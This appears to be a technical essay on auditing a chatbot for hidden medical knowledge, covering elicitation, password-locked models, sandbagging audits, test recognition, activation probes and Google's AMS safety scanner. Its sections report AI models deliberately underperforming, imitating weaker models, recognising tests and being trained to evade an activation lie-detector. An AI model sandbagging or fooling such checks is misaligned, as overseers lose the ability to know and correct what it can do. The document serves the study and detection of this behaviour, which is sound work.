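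Guarding against leaks requires new items, written after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. The items should test established facts in new situations. A question about a drug approved last month would be safe from leaks but useless, because none of the models could have learned the answer. Changing a few words in a public exam question isn't enough, because models can reconstruct a text well from altered copies. The control items should be written the same way, because a leak there could hide a real strength.

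Comparing the suspect with its own base model removes much of the effect of ordinary web text, because both have the same pretraining. A lead over the base could still come from a leak of the probe items. The auditor must also have the right base, and tools that compare weights, such as modelDNA, can help check this. An auditor could choose the wrong base for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the distilled models in the TokenPrint experiment. Its size and tokeniser suggest that it came from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but its documented base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developer had trained further on mathematics. TokenPrint ranked the mathematical model first, but the candidates included only an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, not the base model itself.

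Suppose a model was trained by distillation, starting from a base model that already specialised in mathematics. An auditor who compared its mathematics with that of a general-purpose base would wrongly attribute the mathematical base's skills to the distillation. Compared with the correct base, the model might look ordinary even though it is a specialist. The auditor would still need a panel of unrelated models to show that the base was unusual.

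## What does an unremarkable score show?

Suppose the retailer's chatbot had a pair gap of −9, one point above the panel's mean of −10. Its z-score would be 0.25, and the auditor would have nothing to flag. But with eight panel models and a standard deviation of 4, that result is compatible at the 95% level with medical training that raised the model's gap by up to 9 points. Without the training, the model might have scored well below the panel's mean. An ordinary score is a false negative if the model does have unusual knowledge of the domain.

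### Ordinary ways to miss knowledge

Few of the pairs may cover the subfield in which the model is strong. If a model has a 30-point advantage only in drug interactions, which make up a tenth of the items, the eight-model test would flag it only about 16% of the time. The models in the panel may also have the same knowledge, or the model being tested may decline to answer medical questions.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort an auditor makes to get a model to show what it can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software around two of its models and still treats its results as lower bounds. Better elicitation probably raises scores less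 on multiple-choice questions about drugs than on programming, but it could raise them a lot on a test of task ability, such as a long conversation with a customer.

Even a one-word answer can fail to reflect information the model has. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a model with 0.6 billion parameters could tell if 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by that probability separated valid from invalid with an AUC of 0.89. Adding four worked examples to the prompt removed most of the bias towards "yes" and raised accuracy to about 81%. On true-or-false probe pairs, a model with this bias would score 50% on both halves and have a pair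 gap of zero, regardless of its medical knowledge.

### Why tests set a floor but no ceiling

Researchers are usually cautious about a low score because a better prompt might have raised it. Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes a more general argument for caution, starting from the distinctions a model can draw.

An auditor might ask a model whether indapamide tends to raise lithium levels, which it does, and whether mannitol does, which it doesn't. If the model can't tell the two drugs apart, it must give the same answer to both questions, and the auditor will see a mistake. A model that can tell them apart may answer both correctly, but it could also give the same answer to both, as if it couldn't.

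In symbols, let *P*(*x*) be what a capable model registers of a question *x*, and *Q*(*x*) what a weaker model registers. If the capable model draws every distinction that the weaker one draws, some function *h* converts *P*(*x*) into *Q*(*x*). The weaker model's answer is *E*(*Q*(*x*)), where *E* turns what it registers into a reply. The capable model can give the same answer to every question by computing

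*E*(*h*(*P*(*x*)))

If a model that draws a distinction exactly imitates one that doesn't, no test based only on their answers can tell them apart. Wrong answers therefore can't show that a model fails to draw the distinction unless the auditor assumes it is cooperating, though correct answers can show that it does draw it.

The argument has several assumptions:

- A model's answer depends only on the question and on what the model registers of it. Mahran treats the randomness in sampling as part of the question, and excludes models that remember earlier questions.
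- The capable model knows how the weaker one would answer and can compute that answer. Mahran proves that an exact imitation exists, not that a real model could find it or would try.
- To be sure of exposing a weaker model, the auditor has to ask both questions in a pair that the model confuses. Nobody can ask every question in medicine.

The theory also concerns the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. A model may reliably distinguish indapamide from mannitol without encoding how either drug affects lithium levels.

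An auditor can usually reasonably assume that a shop's chatbot is cooperating, since its developer had little reason to train it to fail medical tests, but should still state the assumption. Treating a poor score as a sign of hidden knowledge would also be a mistake. On Mahran's idealised test, a detector that did so would flag every genuinely weak model and miss every perfect imitator.

### Password-locked models

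To study how well elicitation works, researchers need models known to have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained open models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

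| What the researchers used | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good solutions to tasks with long answers, such as programming | Most of the ability, often from a single example |
| Correct answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions | Most of the ability, after a few hundred examples |
| Solutions from a weaker model | Part of the ability, often far from all of it |
| Only a way to mark the model's own attempts | Most of the ability if the attempts were good enough to begin with, otherwise little or none |
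| Worked examples in the prompt, without training | None |

Marking the model's own attempts is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more frequent by rewarding them. This method did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. The researchers suggest that MMLU needed more examples because a single-letter answer gives a model less to learn from than a full solution.

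Fine-tuning on one locked subject often unlocked others too, but fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little. An auditor who suspects hidden medical knowledge therefore can't rely on fine-tuning with general questions to reveal it.

Later work largely agrees, although results depend on how the model was locked. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), reinforcement learning failed to recover programming ability from a strongly locked model, while fine-tuning on good solutions recovered all of it in about 100 training steps. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's activations instead of its weights. The method matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions for eleven password-locked models, but recovered nothing from models whose internal representations had also been disrupted. According to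 *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), writing the first words of the model's answer for it partly restores a locked ability without any training.

Natural failures may be harder to undo than planted ones. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later. Natural failures also need not involve a password. The same paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A retailer's auditor could check for this by varying how the imaginary customer writes.

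### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After up to 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and activation probes, the second team classified one model correctly. It flagged all three ordinary models and missed one of the two that underperformed.

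The team could then fine-tune the models for up to 80 more hours, and its score rose to two out of five. A single correct demonstration of a test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But a demonstration sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Five models are also too few to estimate error rates.

An auditor who fine-tunes the suspect on medical examples has the same problem, because the examples may teach the model the test format or even some medical knowledge. To control for this, the auditor can fine-tune the panel models on the same examples and compare how far each pair gap moves, but few outside auditors have the access this requires. The auditor should also decide how large an improvement must be to count. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as underperforming only if it scored at least 10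 percentage points higher with its password and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions.

A model might also underperform because it recognises a test. Probe pairs look like exam questions, which is another reason to embed some of them in customer conversations. Several research groups have tried to measure test recognition directly. They compare a model's activations on prompts that are explicitly evaluations with those on prompts that look like ordinary use, then score how well the difference separates new examples of the two kinds.

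To test how much this score depends on wording, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, put the same task text inside 36 combinations of "evaluation" and "ordinary use" wordings and scored four models of different sizes. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Depending on the wording, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Using more wordings would have made the comparison more reliable, while adding test items would hardly have helped. Models may well recognise tests, and an auditor can't rule this out for a suspect model based on a low score from one pair of wordings.

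### Reading recognition from activations

A model's activations might show that it lacks knowledge even when its answers can't. Minder and colleagues read traces of fine-tuning from activations, and these traces point to what a model trained on. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to find out which answer a model recognises as correct, regardless of the answer it gives. The method borrows from a police technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

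1. Collect multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions.
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each option.
3. For each question, subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. Average these differences over all the questions to get a direction, *w*.
4. On a new question, score each option by how far its activations point along *w*. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.

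With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table compares questions the model could answer before anyone changed its behaviour or weights with those it couldn't.

| Test | Right option identified, known questions | Right option identified, unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% | 28% to 40% |
| A password-locked model | 93% | About 30% |
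| Gemma 2 9B before unlearning | 85% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39% | 35% |

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. After unlearning, the method detected almost no more knowledge on questions the model used to be able to answer than on questions it never could. The method therefore distinguished a model that withheld an answer from one that no longer had it available. When Dingeto applied unlearning only to computer security, recognition fell to 34% in that subject, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology.

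An unremarkable score can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, though that matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do now. The bigger problem is that brief fine-tuning can restore some "unlearned" knowledge, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. In another test, Dingeto trained a model to evade the method, and measured recognition fell to the level seen on unknown questions, although the model kept its ability. Mahran's argument also covers activation probes, because a model may still distinguish two internal states that give the same probe reading.

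An auditor with access to the weights could find *w* using general questions, then compare recognition on the specialist and control items for both the suspect model and the panel. This is plausible because directions found with one set of questions worked nearly as well on others, but Dingeto didn't test the method as a search for unusual knowledge.

### Do activations add much?

Villuri and colleagues doubt that activations reveal much that a reader couldn't see in the output. When they had models write conclusions in their own words, activation probes appeared to predict which conclusions were right. But ten simple features of the visible text, including its length and completeness, predicted this as well or better. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the text features reached an AUC of 0.95 and the activation probe reached 0.82. The models mostly failed by writing fragments,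 so their mistakes were easy to see in the text.

On the yes-or-no questions, activations did have a small advantage. For the smallest model, an activation probe scored 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For a model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities.

This criticism only partly undermines Dingeto's results. Villuri and colleagues' models weren't hiding anything, and Dingeto had compared the activation method with signs of hiding in the models' outputs. For the password-locked model, the activation method separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.85 for the outputs. For a model with disrupted internal representations, the outputs did slightly better, at 0.86 against 0.85. Activations had a clearer advantage, 0.72 against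 0.65, on a model Dingeto had trained to sandbag. It makes sense to start with worked examples and output probabilities, where the vendor provides them, and to turn to activations if there is reason to suspect hiding.

### Google's activation scanner

In April 2026 Google released the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which checks whether an open model still has its safety training. It also uses matched pairs of prompts. One asks how to build an explosive device at home, and its partner asks how to build a birdhouse. For each of three safety topics, the scanner runs 16 such pairs through the model, finds the direction in its activations that runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and calculates

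separation = (mean of harmful prompts − mean of harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

where each prompt's value is its position along that direction. A score above 3.5 is a pass, and a score below 2 suggests that the model has no safety training.

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) tested 14 model configurations and reported scores of 3.8 to 8.4 for models with ordinary safety training, 1.1 to 1.3 for "uncensored" versions, and 0.69 for base models. Messenger's *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) later gave a fuller analysis of 14 configurations and also measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests.

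| Type of model | Models | Separation on harmful content | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to follow instructions | 7 | 4.6 to 8.4 for six, 1.4 for Mistral 7B | 5% to 57% for six, 95% for Mistral 7B |
| Edited to stop refusing | 2 | 3.3 and 4.5 | 93% and 100% |
| Fine-tuned to be uncensored | 3 | 1.3, 1.4 and 5.5 | 95%, 82% and 97% |
| Base models | 2 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 88% and 75% |

Messenger classified each of 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner matched the expected category for 10. Two of the four errors reflect the labels more than the scanner, since those models complied with nearly everything and the scanner rated them accordingly. In the other two, the scanner wrongly passed models that complied with almost every harmful request. The scores are also imprecise, with a typical 95% interval 3.4 units wide for 16 pairs. The method tends to overestimate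 separation because it finds the direction and measures the separation on the same prompts. Messenger advises against using the scanner as the only safety check.

A separation of 4 compares two groups of prompts within one model, so it is not equivalent to a z-score of 4, which compares one model with others. Swapping in medical prompts would not make the scanner a test of medical knowledge. Almost any language model's activations would separate a question about lithium from one about hydrangeas, even if the model could answer neither. Dingeto's method comes closer to measuring knowledge because it compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Noël's warning about wording also applies to the scanner, because its directions are built in much the same way as those used for the test-recognition scores.

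### Writing a careful negative report

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A negative report on the retailer's chatbot might therefore include these hypothetical details.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Domains | Drug interactions, dosage and diagnosis, but not surgery or nutrition |
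| Items | 500 new pairs, multiple choice, in three wordings, with the refusal rate for each half |
| Elicitation | The shop's own system prompt, then a plain prompt with worked examples; no fine-tuning and no access to activations |
| Smallest detectable gap | A 12-point increase, with an 80% chance of detection |

The last row depends on the panel and the number of domains. The next table gives the increase in a model's pair gap that the test would flag 80% of the time, assuming normal distributions, a standard deviation of 4 among ordinary models, and a 5% false alarm rate across all domains.

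| Panel size | One domain | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 points | 19 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 15 points |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 10 points | 14 points |

The report should give the smallest detectable increase for each subfield separately, because scores on small sets of items are much noisier. With 50 pairs on drug interactions, the standard deviation among ordinary models would be about 7 points, and the smallest detectable increase about 21. The combined medical score would usually miss models with the 30-point advantage in drug interactions, but the 50-pair test would flag about 97% of them if drug interactions were the only subfield tested, and about two thirds after a Bonferroni correction for ten subfields.
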